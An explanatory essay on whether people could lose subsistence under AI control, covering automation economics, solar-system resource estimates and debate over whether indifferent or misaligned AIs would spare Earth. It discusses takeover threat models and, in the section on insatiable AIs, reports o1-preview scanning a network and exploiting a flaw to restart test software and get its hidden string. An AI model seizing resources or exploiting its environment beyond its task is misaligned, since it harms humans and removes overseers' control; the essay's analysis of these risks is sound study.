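# Whether resource scarcity could leave humans without subsistence under AI control

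## What the question asks

Under AI control, AI systems rather than people would decide how resources are used. Several writers on artificial intelligence think that people could then lack subsistence, meaning the food, water, warmth and shelter they need to stay alive, even in a world far richer than today's.

Humans need very little of the Sun's energy. According to figures in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, by the AI-risk researcher Yudkowsky, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep every living body going. Growing food and heating houses take more. Far more sunlight than 800 gigawatts falls on Earth, which catches less than one part in two billion of the light the Sun gives off. Suppose AIs build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors around the Sun that capture most of its light. The sunlight they would give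 up by leaving a gap for Earth is about as small a share of the total as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Yudkowsky argues that AIs would not leave the gap merely because they would lose so little, just as Arnault does not send strangers $77 merely because he would hardly miss it.

Other writers fear a similar outcome from rising prices, without any seizure of power. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes at length a passage from *Robot* (1999) in which the roboticist Hans Moravec pictured robot industries in a completely free market bidding against each other for matter, energy and space. The bidding drives prices out of human reach, and people who cannot afford the necessities of life die out. Moravec thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output and using the money to support people.

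### Three questions

Three separate questions are easy to confuse here. Is there physically enough energy, land and material to keep everyone alive? Would whoever controls these resources provide people with subsistence? Could people get it for themselves, by buying it or by claiming it under an enforced law?

A reassuring answer to the physical question doesn't settle the other two. Yudkowsky grants that the solar system is large but argues that its size gives an AI no reason to leave anything for humans. Earlier, in *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec described a case in which the goods exist and nobody wishes anyone harm, but people still go without because of the way money circulates. In his future, robots take over farming and manufacturing, while most people earn their living by serving or amusing other people. Today, workers in farming and manufacturing spend part of their wages on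 services, and service workers spend that money on food and goods. Robots don't buy services, so as they replace the last workers in the basic industries, money flows into those industries and stops coming back out. In what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can pay for.

He did not think this would actually happen, since shareholders would keep spending their dividends and voters without shares would tax the robot industries. But the example is useful to compare with his later one, because prices move in opposite directions. In the warehouse story, goods become very cheap but people's incomes fall even faster, while in the bidding story, inputs such as land and energy become too expensive. Whether people can buy what they need therefore depends on their means and on who is bidding against them, as well as on how cheaply goods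 can be produced.

### Two cases

The answers also depend on how AIs gain control and which existing institutions survive. In a takeover, misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals differ from those their makers intended) seize effectively all power, rather than acquiring it through deals with humans that they honor. Courts, contracts and money then matter only to the extent that the AIs want them to. Much of the argument about takeover concerns an indifferent AI, one whose goals give no weight to whether humans live.

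The other case is a market economy that keeps its property law but no longer needs human labour because of full automation, meaning that AI and robots can produce everything people consume at a lower cost than paying humans to do it. Artificial general intelligence, which *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines as the ability of AI systems to perform all tasks that humans can perform, might not be enough. A machine could meet that definition but cost more to run than a person costs to hire, and employers would then still have a reason to hire people. By December 2026, AI was improving fast, but full automation had not arrived and the economy still depended on human work.

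In this market economy, AI systems may run the farms, power stations and banks, and so decide from day to day how to use nearly everything, within rules about who owns what. This could happen without a seizure of power. Joy also quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose killings he condemns but whose reasoning he took seriously. Kaczynski described people handing over one decision after another because the machines' decisions bring better results, until the system is too complex for anyone to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide.

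The question has to be answered separately for a market economy and for a takeover by AIs that ignore human property. In a fully automated market economy, a retired woman who lives on dividends probably does well, because automation makes companies more productive and she owns part of them. A young man who owns nothing and has just lost his job to a machine may starve unless someone gives him money or a government taxes others on his behalf. After a takeover, the woman's shares are worthless. If the AIs care a little whether humans live, they feed both people, but if they are indifferent, neither person has a claim to food that the AIs would recognise. Even a good argument that share ownership protects people therefore applies only to the market case, and an argument about an AI's goals is little help in working out what an unemployed man can buy while property law holds.

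### The economics behind it

Most of the reasoning about the market case uses a handful of terms from ordinary economics.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, and in a competitive market it sets the input's price. If ten workers on a farm bring in 100 sacks of grain and an eleventh raises the harvest to 106, the marginal product of a worker is six sacks, and wages settle at about that level. In this reasoning, the wage does not depend on how much food a worker needs. If a robot can bring in the same six sacks and costs one sack to run, a farmer will not keep paying a person six, and may not pay even the three that the person needs to stay alive.

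Returns to scale describe how output changes when a producer doubles every input it can. A workshop has constant returns if doubling its staff, machines and timber exactly doubles the number of chairs it makes. Returns are increasing if output more than doubles, as when a pipeline built with twice the steel carries more than twice the oil. They are decreasing if output less than doubles, as when a farmer puts twice the workers and tractors on the same field.

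The field in that last example is a fixed factor, an input whose supply investment cannot increase. Land is the standard case, and sunlight is another. In economics, rent is the income the owner of a fixed factor receives because the factor is scarce. If twenty farmers want a field that only two wanted before, its owner can charge more without having improved it.

The Malthusian pattern is named after the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus, who described it in 1798. In the philosopher Bostrom's (2009) retelling, when the poor become better off, more of their children survive, the population outgrows the food supply, and most people end up back at subsistence. A valley that learns to grow twice as much grain ends up with about twice as many people, each as poor as before. The prediction has done badly for humans, whose output has grown faster than their population in recent centuries.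 A reviewer at the economics site Econlib calls it a colossal failure for centuries, but thinks it finally becomes apt once someone can copy minds like software. Raising a new human worker takes about twenty years, while a factory can make machine workers without that delay.

As machine workers multiply, they push down the marginal product of labour. If production also needs a fixed factor, such as land, output cannot keep pace with the number of workers, and a growing share of it goes to the factor's owners as rent. A person who has only labour to sell then earns less, while the land that grows their food costs more.

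### Where the question came from

The economic part of the question dates back to at least 1821, when David Ricardo wrote about how machines that directly replace labour would affect wages and population. The modern version dates from the 1990s, when Moravec wrote about robots and the economist Robin Hanson wrote about copied minds.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that people learn to scan a brain and run it on a computer before they learn to program an equally capable AI. Such an "upload" could work, and anyone with the hardware could copy it. Hanson's example is an upload who is a contract lawyer. She agrees to a copy if she thinks its life would be worth living on the wages it could earn, after paying off the loan for its hardware. Her copies can reason the same way about making further copies, and each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the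 wage. Most uploads may refuse to take part, but a few willing ones can fill the market. The wage falls close to the lowest that any one of them will accept, and many of the lawyers still working are copies of her.

Hanson argued that, over time, selection favours minds that value life even when it is hard, so subsistence becomes the limit. This is subsistence for an upload, which needs hardware and power but no food. Ordinary people would lose their wages too, but Hanson expected total wealth to rise, and thought most people could stop working and still grow richer if they owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads. His later book *The Age of Em* repeats both forecasts, with copied minds on near-subsistence wages and humans living comfortably at the edges of their society.

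Hanson also put the argument into a standard growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output is Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ, where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and training, and M is ordinary computers. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. The wage equals the marginal product of labour, αY/L. If machines raise the amount of labour tenfold while output only quadruples, the wage falls to four tenths of its old level for both humans and machines.

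With numbers that Hanson considered conservative (α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02), doubling every input multiplies output by only about 1.7, so returns are decreasing. Even so, once machines replace workers, the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Wages fall as fast as the price of computers, which Hanson assumed to halve every two years. He noted that wages might drop below human subsistence if machines can subsist on less. Income per person could still rise rapidly if people keep a constant fraction of the capital, and wages could recover if customers insist on humans for some services. The model has a single all-purpose product and no separate entry for land or sunlight, so we can't use it to work out whether food would become expensive relative to everything else. That was Moravec's concern, and the economist Korinek later took it up in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return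 of Malthus* (2018), using a model that treats humans and AIs alike.

Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which deals with "multipolar" worlds, where no single agent takes over. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists the conditions Bostrom had in mind as cheap substitutes for human workers that arrive quickly, little regulation, and strong protection of property. Wages then settle near the price of the substitutes, possibly below what a human needs to live. All income comes from capital, so people who own some become very wealthy, while those who own none depend on charity or redistribution, though a small fraction of total income might be enough to support them.

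Bostrom added a condition to the Malthusian part of the argument. Population is likely to grow to the limit of resources if every new mind receives a share of a common pool at creation. This can be avoided if the makers of each new mind have to provide for it from their own resources. Giving every newcomer an equal income, as a humane response to unemployment, could therefore impoverish everyone if it covered minds that others can copy at will.

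The blog Afflictor reprints a passage from the chapter that compares workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs at first made horses' work more valuable, but cars and tractors later replaced it. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, and owners sold many of the surplus animals to meatpackers. Bostrom wrote that the downside for human workers could also extend to "starvation and death". The comparison is a fair warning about wages, but it is a weaker guide to whether people would starve, because people, unlike horses, can own property and vote for redistribution.

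## What it takes to keep people alive, and what Earth and the solar system hold

Earth has enough energy and material to keep its present population alive many times over. The size of the surplus depends on whether we count the energy food contains or the far greater energy needed to grow it, and on whether we include the solar system's resources, most of which nobody can yet mine.

### Food, water and nutrients

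A human body running on 100 watts needs about 2,070 kilocalories a day. For all 8.2 billion people, that is 0.8 terawatts (trillion watts) of food energy. *Life in the Cosmological Future* (Mautner 2005), which calculates how much life the solar system could hold, implies the same 100 watts per person, since it uses 2 watts per kilogram and a 50-kilogram body.

Wheat, rice and most other crops store about 2 percent of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them as plant matter in favourable conditions, according to *Improving crop yield potential*, a review of plant biology. Maize and sugarcane, which have a more efficient form of photosynthesis, store about 3 percent. Breeding could raise these figures somewhat, since *Coordination of carbon assimilation, allocation, and utilization for systemic improvement* puts the theoretical limits at 4.6 and 6 percent. People can eat only about half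 of a grain plant, so roughly 1 percent of the solar energy reaching a good field ends up as food. Feeding everyone therefore takes about 80 terawatts of sunlight, or 160 if the crops are half as efficient.

*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* estimates that about 90,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth's surface, which is an average of about 175 watts per square metre over day and night. At that average, the crops need between 45 and 95 million hectares of land. A field trial suggests a similar area. In *The Colonization of Space*, the physicist O'Neill (1974) cites plots in the Philippines where Richard Bradfield grew several crops a year and fed 72 people per hectare. At that yield, 8.2 billion people need about 115 million hectares.

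Farmers use far more land than that. World cropland, excluding pasture, covered 1.57 billion hectares in 2023, according to Miller Magazine's *Global grain output under pressure*, or one hectare for every five people. Many fields lie bare for half the year or lack water and fertiliser, and much of the harvest is fed to livestock, turned into fuel or wasted. Perhaps a tenth of today's cropland would therefore be enough just to keep people alive, provided it was good land and ordinary farms could match the yields of experimental plots.

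A person drinks two or three litres of water a day, but growing a day's food commonly takes 2,000 to 5,000 litres, most of which the plants release as vapour. For everyone, that is very roughly a tenth of the rain and snow that falls on land. The total supply is ample, but some regions still run short because water has to be in the right place. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reports in *Renewable water availability per person drops 7 percent in a decade* that pressure on scarce fresh water is increasing in several regions. With enough energy, people can desalinate seawater and pump it inland, so water shortages are partly due to a lack of power and pipes.

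O'Neill's diet includes 52 grams of usable protein a day, which contains about 8 grams of nitrogen, or 25 million tonnes a year for the whole population. Air is mostly nitrogen, so the supply is practically unlimited, but plants can't use it until bacteria or factories convert it. Today's fertiliser factories use around 1 percent of the world's energy.

Phosphorus has no such reservoir in the air. People need about 2 million tonnes of it a year in their food, and mining companies dig up more than ten times that amount, much of which washes off fields. Known reserves of phosphate rock would last about 300 years at the present rate. The crust holds far more, in rock too poor to be worth mining today. With cheap energy and machines, miners could work poorer rock, or farmers could recover more of the phosphorus they now lose.

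### Warmth and shelter

A body gives off nearly all the energy in its food as heat, so four people in a small, well-insulated room already supply 400 watts of heating. Most homes need more than that in winter. A one-kilowatt heater that runs a third of the time averages 330 watts, and cooking, pumping water and making building materials add to the total. Mautner allows 1,000 watts per person for an industrial society, which looks generous for bare subsistence and comes to 8.2 terawatts for everyone.

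The world already produces more than twice as much. Total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of 19 terawatts, or about 2,300 watts per person. The figure covers aircraft, steelworks and data centres as well as homes, but excludes the sunlight that grows crops. The average doesn't show how energy is distributed, and some people already go cold or hungry at this level of supply.

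### Keeping the planet, or only the people

Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 170,000 terawatts, and a little over half of it reaches the surface. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, gives the fraction of a star's light that a planet intercepts as r²/4R², where r is the planet's radius and R is its distance from the star. This is the area of the planet's disc, πr², divided by the area of the sphere over which the light has spread, 4πR². Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

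| Use | Power (terawatts) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Human metabolism | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Warmth and shelter at 1,000 watts per person | 8.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| World energy supply in 2025 | 19 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Sunlight on intensively farmed crops | 80–160 | 2–4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| All sunlight that reaches Earth | 170,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 200,000 times as much energy as all human bodies use in the same time. In Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault's fortune, $77 represents all of that sunlight. On the same scale, the energy in people's food would be less than a twentieth of a cent.

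That amount would not keep people alive, at least not with crops. Plants need a hundred or more units of light energy for each unit of food energy, and people also need heat, water and shelter. The light for intensive farming is a more realistic minimum, and it comes to a few cents on Yudkowsky's scale. Making food in factories directly from carbon dioxide, water and electricity might take less energy, but no one feeds a population that way.

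Keeping only the people alive, including growing their crops, takes between a two-thousandth and a thousandth of the sunlight that Earth receives. They would live in heated buildings and eat food grown under lamps or in a few sunlit regions. Forests, oceans and weather depend on the rest of the sunlight. An AI that wanted humans to survive, but cared nothing for how they lived or for other species, would have a reason to choose this option because it uses less energy. An AI that wanted to preserve Earth as it is would have to leave the planet its full 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, which is still a minute share, and keep its own waste heat away from the planet.

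### Dyson swarms

To use a large part of the Sun's output, an AI would have to build in space. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Dyson proposed that a growing technical civilisation would eventually surround its star with an artificial biosphere. When readers pictured a solid shell, Dyson replied that this was "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a loose swarm of objects, each on its own orbit, as Wright recounts in *Dyson Spheres* (2020). One problem with a shell, Wright explains, is that the star's gravity exerts no net force on it wherever the star sits inside, so nothing stops the shell from drifting until it hits the star. Separate collectors avoid this because each one orbits the star.

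A swarm that covers a star in all directions needs an enormous number of collectors. *Ground to Dust* (2025), a paper on how such swarms break up, notes that both the size and the number of the collectors make collisions harder to avoid. People or machines therefore have to keep steering them.

Dyson suggested using material from Jupiter, whose mass would make a layer two or three metres thick at twice Earth's distance from the Sun. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years, and most of the planet is hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials. According to *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023), all the rocky material in the solar system, including the cores of the giant planets, would make a layer only 8 centimetres thick at Earth's distance. This shortage is a serious objection to building homes all around the Sun, but a much weaker one to building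 thin mirrors or solar panels.

Mercury would be an easier place to start. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) describes machines that mine the planet to build a swarm of solar collectors and launch them into orbit. The paper estimates that the swarm could be finished in decades, because energy from the first collectors would go into making more. The swarm would then be used to lift gas off the Sun, which would slow the Sun's ageing and keep Earth habitable for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. If whoever controlled the swarm had other aims, it could also be used to block Earth's sunlight.

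That swarm orbits at only ten times the Sun's radius, so a simple gap for Earth would let through far more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The Sun is a disc in our sky rather than a point, so a gap that leaves the whole disc in view must be nearly as wide as the Sun. By simple geometry, such a gap would take up about 0.2 percent of the swarm, and almost all the light escaping through it would miss Earth. The builders could avoid most of this loss by filling the gap and using mirrors to send Earth its usual amount of light. The loss from a gap comes close to Yudkowsky's figure only if the collectors orbit near Earth's distance from the Sun.

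Collectors beyond Earth's orbit need no gap. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) calculates that a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity while warming Earth by less than 3 degrees. That is about 800 billion times what humanity uses now. The sphere would take 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. An enormous industry in space is therefore physically compatible with a living Earth, as long as its builders accept some limits on where the collectors go.

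### How many people the materials could support

The Sun could power more than 10²³ people at 1,000 watts each, so energy would not be the first thing to run out if people spread through the solar system. Published estimates of how many people could live there depend on materials, and above all on how well people recycle them.

O'Neill estimated that the material in the asteroid belt, which he put at 4 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, could support at least 20,000 times the population of his day, or about 78 trillion people. They would live in pairs of rotating cylinders, each about four miles across and sixteen miles long, with soil, parkland and lakes inside. *Space Resources*, an encyclopedia article by the planetary scientist John S. Lewis, estimates that the belt could support about 10 quadrillion people, over a hundred times as many, until the Sun dies.

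The two estimates are closer than they look, because O'Neill gives his colonists a lot of room. His colonies hold about a hundredth of the people their farmland could feed. If each full-size colony held the 20 million people he considered its ecological limit, the same asteroids would house nearly 6 quadrillion. Lewis's total also assumes an economy that recycles everything and runs on sunlight.

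According to Mautner, nitrogen limits how much life carbon-rich asteroids could support, because it would run out before any other nutrient. Hot water can extract 0.008 grams of nitrogen from a kilogram of the Murchison meteorite, which Mautner takes as typical of these asteroids. A kilogram of living matter contains about 17 grams, so a kilogram of rock has enough for only about half a gram of living matter. If the asteroids have a total mass of 10²² kilograms and each person depends on a tonne of plants and other organisms, there is enough nitrogen for 4.8 quadrillion people. Bacteria, algae and plants grew on meteorite material in Mautner's experiments, so at least the basic chemistry works.

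Estimates that the asteroids could support quadrillions of people depend on near-perfect recycling as well as on the asteroids' resources, because air leaks out of habitats and nutrients end up in forms that nothing can use. Mautner considers a slower plan in which people extract all the nitrogen, not just the soluble part, but spread its use over the five billion years that the Sun will last. If they lose one part in ten thousand of their living matter each year, the asteroids support a steady 1.2 trillion people. By the same formula, a loss of 1 percent a year reduces that to 12 billion. Mautner's figure for the mass of the asteroids is about ten times what O'Neill's volume implies, and using O'Neill's figure reduces the 12 billion to little more than a billion, fewer than are alive today.

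The Moon has plenty of oxygen, aluminium, titanium and silicon in its minerals, but very little hydrogen, carbon or nitrogen. Mars has carbon dioxide, frozen water and a thin atmosphere that is 2.7 percent nitrogen. Saturn's moon Titan has a thick atmosphere of nitrogen and methane. The comets beyond Neptune may contain 100 to 10,000 times as much material as Mautner's asteroids, though sunlight there is very weak. Uranus has helium-3, a possible fuel for fusion reactors, though no one has yet built a power station that could use it. Lewis also estimates that the planet has enough helium-3 to power 10 billion people at European or North American levels for a million billion years.

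Steady growth would use up even these quantities. At the growth rate of the late 1960s, just under 2 percent a year, O'Neill's 20,000-fold increase would take about 500 years. The economy in Hanson's model of machine intelligence doubles every 18 months, and if its use of materials grew as fast as its output, it would increase 20,000-fold in 21 years. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) suggests that a limit of one-eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt would hardly constrain anyone for a long time. But an economy that has used an eighth of a resource needs only three more doublings to use all of it. The solar system can safely be said to hold more than people need only while its users are people, or machines that stop growing.

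### What anyone can reach today

All these estimates count what exists, but people currently have almost no access to it. The NESS's *Mining Asteroids* (2025), a science blog post, begins, "We are not close to mining asteroids." Space agencies have brought back about 127 grams of asteroid material, nearly all of it from Bennu. *How we can mine asteroids for space food*, which proposes turning the carbon compounds in asteroids into food, estimates that feeding one astronaut for a year would take between 5,000 and 160,000 tonnes of rock.

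The first targets would probably be asteroids that pass near Earth. Astronomers knew of more than 40,000 by 2025, according to EBSCO's reference article on asteroid mining, and Lewis notes that landing on nearly a fifth of them requires a smaller change in speed than landing on the Moon. The much larger metal-rich asteroid Psyche is in the main belt. A NASA probe launched in 2023 should reach it in 2029 to study it rather than mine it.

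Launch has become much cheaper, but it is still a very expensive way to deliver food. O'Neill budgeted $425 a pound in 1972 dollars for freight from Earth to his first colony, or around $7,000 a kilogram in today's money. In 2025 a Falcon 9 launch had a list price of about $70 million, or $3,000 to $4,000 for each kilogram it could carry to low Earth orbit, which is closer than O'Neill's colony would have been. Launch prices are now roughly what O'Neill wanted, but no colony has been built. At Falcon 9 prices, sending up the two kilograms of food he allowed each colonist per day would cost $6,000 to $8,000.

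O'Neill planned to send as little as possible from Earth. His first colony, for 10,000 people, would weigh 500,000 tonnes, with 98 percent of that coming from the Moon. The other 10,000 tonnes would have to come from Earth, including 5,400 tonnes of hydrogen for making water and 600 tonnes of dried food. The Moon's soil would also need added nitrates before crops could grow in it. The colony would be short of the light elements that living things need most, and O'Neill expected to get those from asteroids only later.

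Recycling is more advanced, but crews still depend on deliveries. Equipment on the International Space Station recovers about 98 percent of the crew's water. Almost all their food comes from Earth, as do the seeds and nutrients for the few salad plants they grow. No crew in space has lived on food grown from its own recycled waste.

For people on Earth, every input to food except sunlight comes from the planet itself: soil, fresh water, phosphate rock, seeds, and the nitrogen and carbon dioxide in the air. An AI-run industry might develop the rest of the solar system much faster than human space agencies have. It would still have to start with Earth's mines, power stations and land, and until it had built enough in space, it would draw on the same planet that feeds everyone.

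## The argument that abundance keeps humans safe

Space holds so much more than Earth that some people expect superintelligent AIs, meaning AIs far more capable than any human, to leave us alone. There are two ways to reach this conclusion. We can call one of them the elsewhere argument:

1. Nearly all the energy and material in the solar system lies outside Earth.
2. AIs can work in space far more easily than humans can.
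3. So AIs will get what they need from space and have no use for Earth.
4. AIs will not take what they have no use for, so humans keep Earth.

The other is the small-price argument, which allows that AIs could find a use for Earth:

1. Keeping humans alive would cost AIs a minute share of their income.
2. AIs will pay a price that small.
3. So AIs will keep humans alive.

The claims about quantities are sound. The doubtful steps are the ones about what AIs will do.

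### Going elsewhere

In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Tipler (2015) argues that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs can expand into the entire universe, so they "will leave the Earth, and never look back". He compares them to the early humans who left the East African Rift Valley and had no wish to return. The comparison is odd because humans spread over the rest of the world without giving up the Rift Valley, and people still farm it today. Tipler also thinks AIs might take other planets apart, but an AI that dismantled Mars for its material would need some reason not to do the same to Earth.

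The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber used similar premises in a keynote reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). He said AIs will realise that most resources are in space rather than in the thin film of the biosphere, and will set their own goals and spread across the galaxy. But he concluded that humans will lose their place as the crown of creation, which does not imply that they will be safe.

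The weak point is step 3, since having plenty elsewhere does not make Earth useless. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book on AI risk, compare our position to that of chimpanzees. Hardly anyone wishes chimpanzees harm, and humans already have plenty of land, but both chimpanzee species are endangered because people also want the land and wood in their habitat and can take it without giving up what they have. Similarly, the asteroid belt contains far more metal than Australia, but companies mine Australia because it is closer. Earth is also closer for AIs that people build here, at least at the start.

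Machines might still prefer space, which has no rain or mud, and where they could avoid lifting everything out of a deep gravity well. This is a fair reason to expect a mature AI industry to get its metal from asteroids. But it would not protect Earth's sunlight, because collectors in space can intercept it without anything landing here.

AIs that leave Earth could also come back, or send something more dangerous. Elon University's account of Moravec's ideas describes a scenario in which a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research robots unsupervised in space. The robots compete, evolve quickly and become a serious problem for the humans who stayed on Earth.

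### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered an argument he had heard from effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. They argued that AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system has far more resources elsewhere. Yudkowsky replied that Bernard Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he has $170 billion, and $77 is about the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving even a small gap for Earth would give them slightly less energy for everything else they want to do.

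Yudkowsky says the comparison makes the narrow point that whether Arnault buys a $77 cookie depends almost entirely on whether he wants it, and very little on the size of his fortune. Someone with far less money could also afford the cookie. Even a billionaire who spent money at random would be unlikely to buy any particular thing, because $170 billion pays for only about 2.2 billion purchases at that price and there are far more things to buy. Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that humans could trade for their sunlight, a hope that depends on what human work would be worth to an AI.

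An AI that can use one more unit of energy can use Earth's, however much it already has. This defeats the argument that AIs would leave Earth alone because they could get resources elsewhere. The other argument is that sparing humans would take only a small share of an AI's resources. It still holds, but only if AIs want humans to live or want something else that they can get by sparing them, a premise its supporters often leave unstated. Needing few resources would make it easier for AIs to act on such a wish, but wouldn't give them one. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that cared about humans could easily keep them alive, and wouldn't need a large solar system to do so.

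Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, argues both that a superintelligence could get its resources more easily in outer space and that keeping humans well would take a negligible share of them. Unlike most people who make these arguments, Van Belle also proposes motives for keeping humans well. A superintelligence might do so because it hopes that its own, more powerful successors will treat it as it treated humans. Van Belle is highly confident in this motive, but equally confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs ahead of ours, and admits that no empirical evidence supports the list of motives.

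### Objections to the comparison

The Arnault example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* drew a lot of criticism in the comments. One reader pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in the example. Anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right.

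Another reader thought Arnault refuses strangers because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost about $630 billion, more than three times his fortune, whereas an AI would have to spare only one Earth. A third reader replied that an advanced AI might hear equally good claims from earlier AI models, or from any number of other species, and have no particular reason to favour humans. Humans built the first AIs and would be asking to keep something they already have, but these facts matter only to an AI that cares about its origins or about prior possession.

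One commenter also thought that Yudkowsky had overstated how much an AI would give up by sparing Earth, because it could eventually draw on the whole reachable universe. That would make Earth's share of the available resources smaller by a factor of about 10²⁰. The correction is reasonable, but it helps humans only if the AI has some reason to give up anything for them.

So Arnault is a poor stand-in for an indifferent AI, because he cares about some other people. But this criticism doesn't save the elsewhere argument, because each of these readers assumes the AI has some concern for humans, which the argument was supposed to do without.

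A better objection in the comments doesn't depend on such concern. An AI would have reason to take Earth only if the gain exceeded the loss, even if the loss would be small. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it doesn't because it would lose more than it gained. Earth's light is worth so little to an AI that has everything else that a tiny risk could deter it. Suppose the AI sees one chance in a billion that seizing Earth would start a fight in which it loses half of what it owns. Its expected loss is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income, slightly more than the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ it would gain.

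The two sides then disagreed about whether an AI would face even that much risk. One expected a superintelligence to have weapons that could kill everyone before anyone could react, while losing practically nothing itself. The other expected such weapons to develop gradually, which would give people time to build defences. Humans who stay alive might also build a rival AI one day, and if the chance of that exceeds one in a billion, by the same arithmetic the AI would do better to get rid of them. When the direct gain from Earth is this small, the AI's decision depends almost entirely on which risks it takes seriously.

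### Wants that can be filled

An AI might also leave Earth alone because it already has enough. Yudkowsky and Soares use oxygen as an example of something people want only up to a point. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land keeps stockpiling canisters of air. An AI whose wants were all like this would be satiable, meaning that beyond some amount, more resources would be worth nothing to it.

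Suppose an AI can collect 1,000 units of energy and humans need one. The real share is over two million times smaller, even if humans needed all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The table compares a satiable AI with one that values each extra unit less than the one before (diminishing returns) and one that values every unit equally.

| The AI's wants | Value of 1,000 units | Value of 999 units | Loss from sparing humans |
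|---|---|---|---|
| Full at 500 units | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Diminishing returns (log₁₀ of the units) | 3 | 2.9996 | 0.0004 |
| Every unit worth the same | 1,000 | 999 | 1 |

Each row has its own scale, so the losses can't be compared directly. For the AI with diminishing returns, a tenfold increase in energy adds 1, so a loss of 0.0004 is trivial. But if this AI is indifferent to humans and can take the last unit without giving anything up, it will. Only the satiable AI gains nothing by taking it, and only if its wants are satisfied early enough. If satisfying them took 5,000 units, it would take everything, just like the AI that values every unit equally.

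An AI with enough energy also has no reason to protect anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it might still treat humans as competitors or as a threat because they could build a rival AI, or it might destroy their habitat while gathering what it needs. The safest kind of AI in the table is therefore safe only if humans don't interfere with it and it can meet its needs without harming them.

### Why AIs might be insatiable

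Yudkowsky's first reason for expecting insatiable AIs is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training them to do so also trains them to persist. His example is o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, it had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a bug had kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found a flaw that gave it control over part of the test system, and started a new copy of the software with a command to print the string.

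The model was impressively persistent, but its task could be finished. Getting the string completed the test, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the model was trying to get more strings or more computers. To conclude from this example that an AI would try to take all the Sun's light, we also have to assume that training produces goals with no end point.

Game-playing programs provide evidence on both sides. Yudkowsky notes that the chess program Stockfish fights for every pawn, and that building a version that gave pawns away once it was certain to win would take extra work. Commenters replied with examples of programs that do give up part of a lead. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, often let a lead of one or two points shrink to half a point near the end, because its makers had trained it to win rather than to win by a lot. Go programs that aim for the largest possible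 margin are said to be much more aggressive. A highly skilled program can evidently have a goal that can be fully met, though AlphaGo still beat its opponents while pursuing one.

Another reader questioned whether relentless AIs would sell. Many customers would rather hear that a task is impossible than have an AI do it in some bizarre way, so the most capable system may not be the most profitable. This objection seems strong for office software, but it is weaker for curing cancer or ageing, the problems that Yudkowsky has in mind and that AI companies say they want to solve.

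His second reason is that there will be many AIs, and a single insatiable one may be enough to threaten everyone. Some people stop working after they earn a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going. If OpenAI stopped at easygoing AIs, Meta or some other company would develop AI further. But an insatiable AI threatens everyone only if the others can't or won't restrain it. Humans restrain one another, as a commenter observed, and powerful AIs might do the same. Satiable AIs would at least have a motive to protect the resources they already use, though that motive might not extend to the resources humans need.

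The third reason comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who conclude that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them has no limit. Suppose training gives an AI a hundred goals, and a single power station satisfies ninety-nine of them. All further energy then goes to the hundredth, even if it was the least important. Even a modest goal could have no limit. An AI that only wants one car to be red could keep using energy to check that it is still red, or to defend it against anyone who might repaint it, including aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

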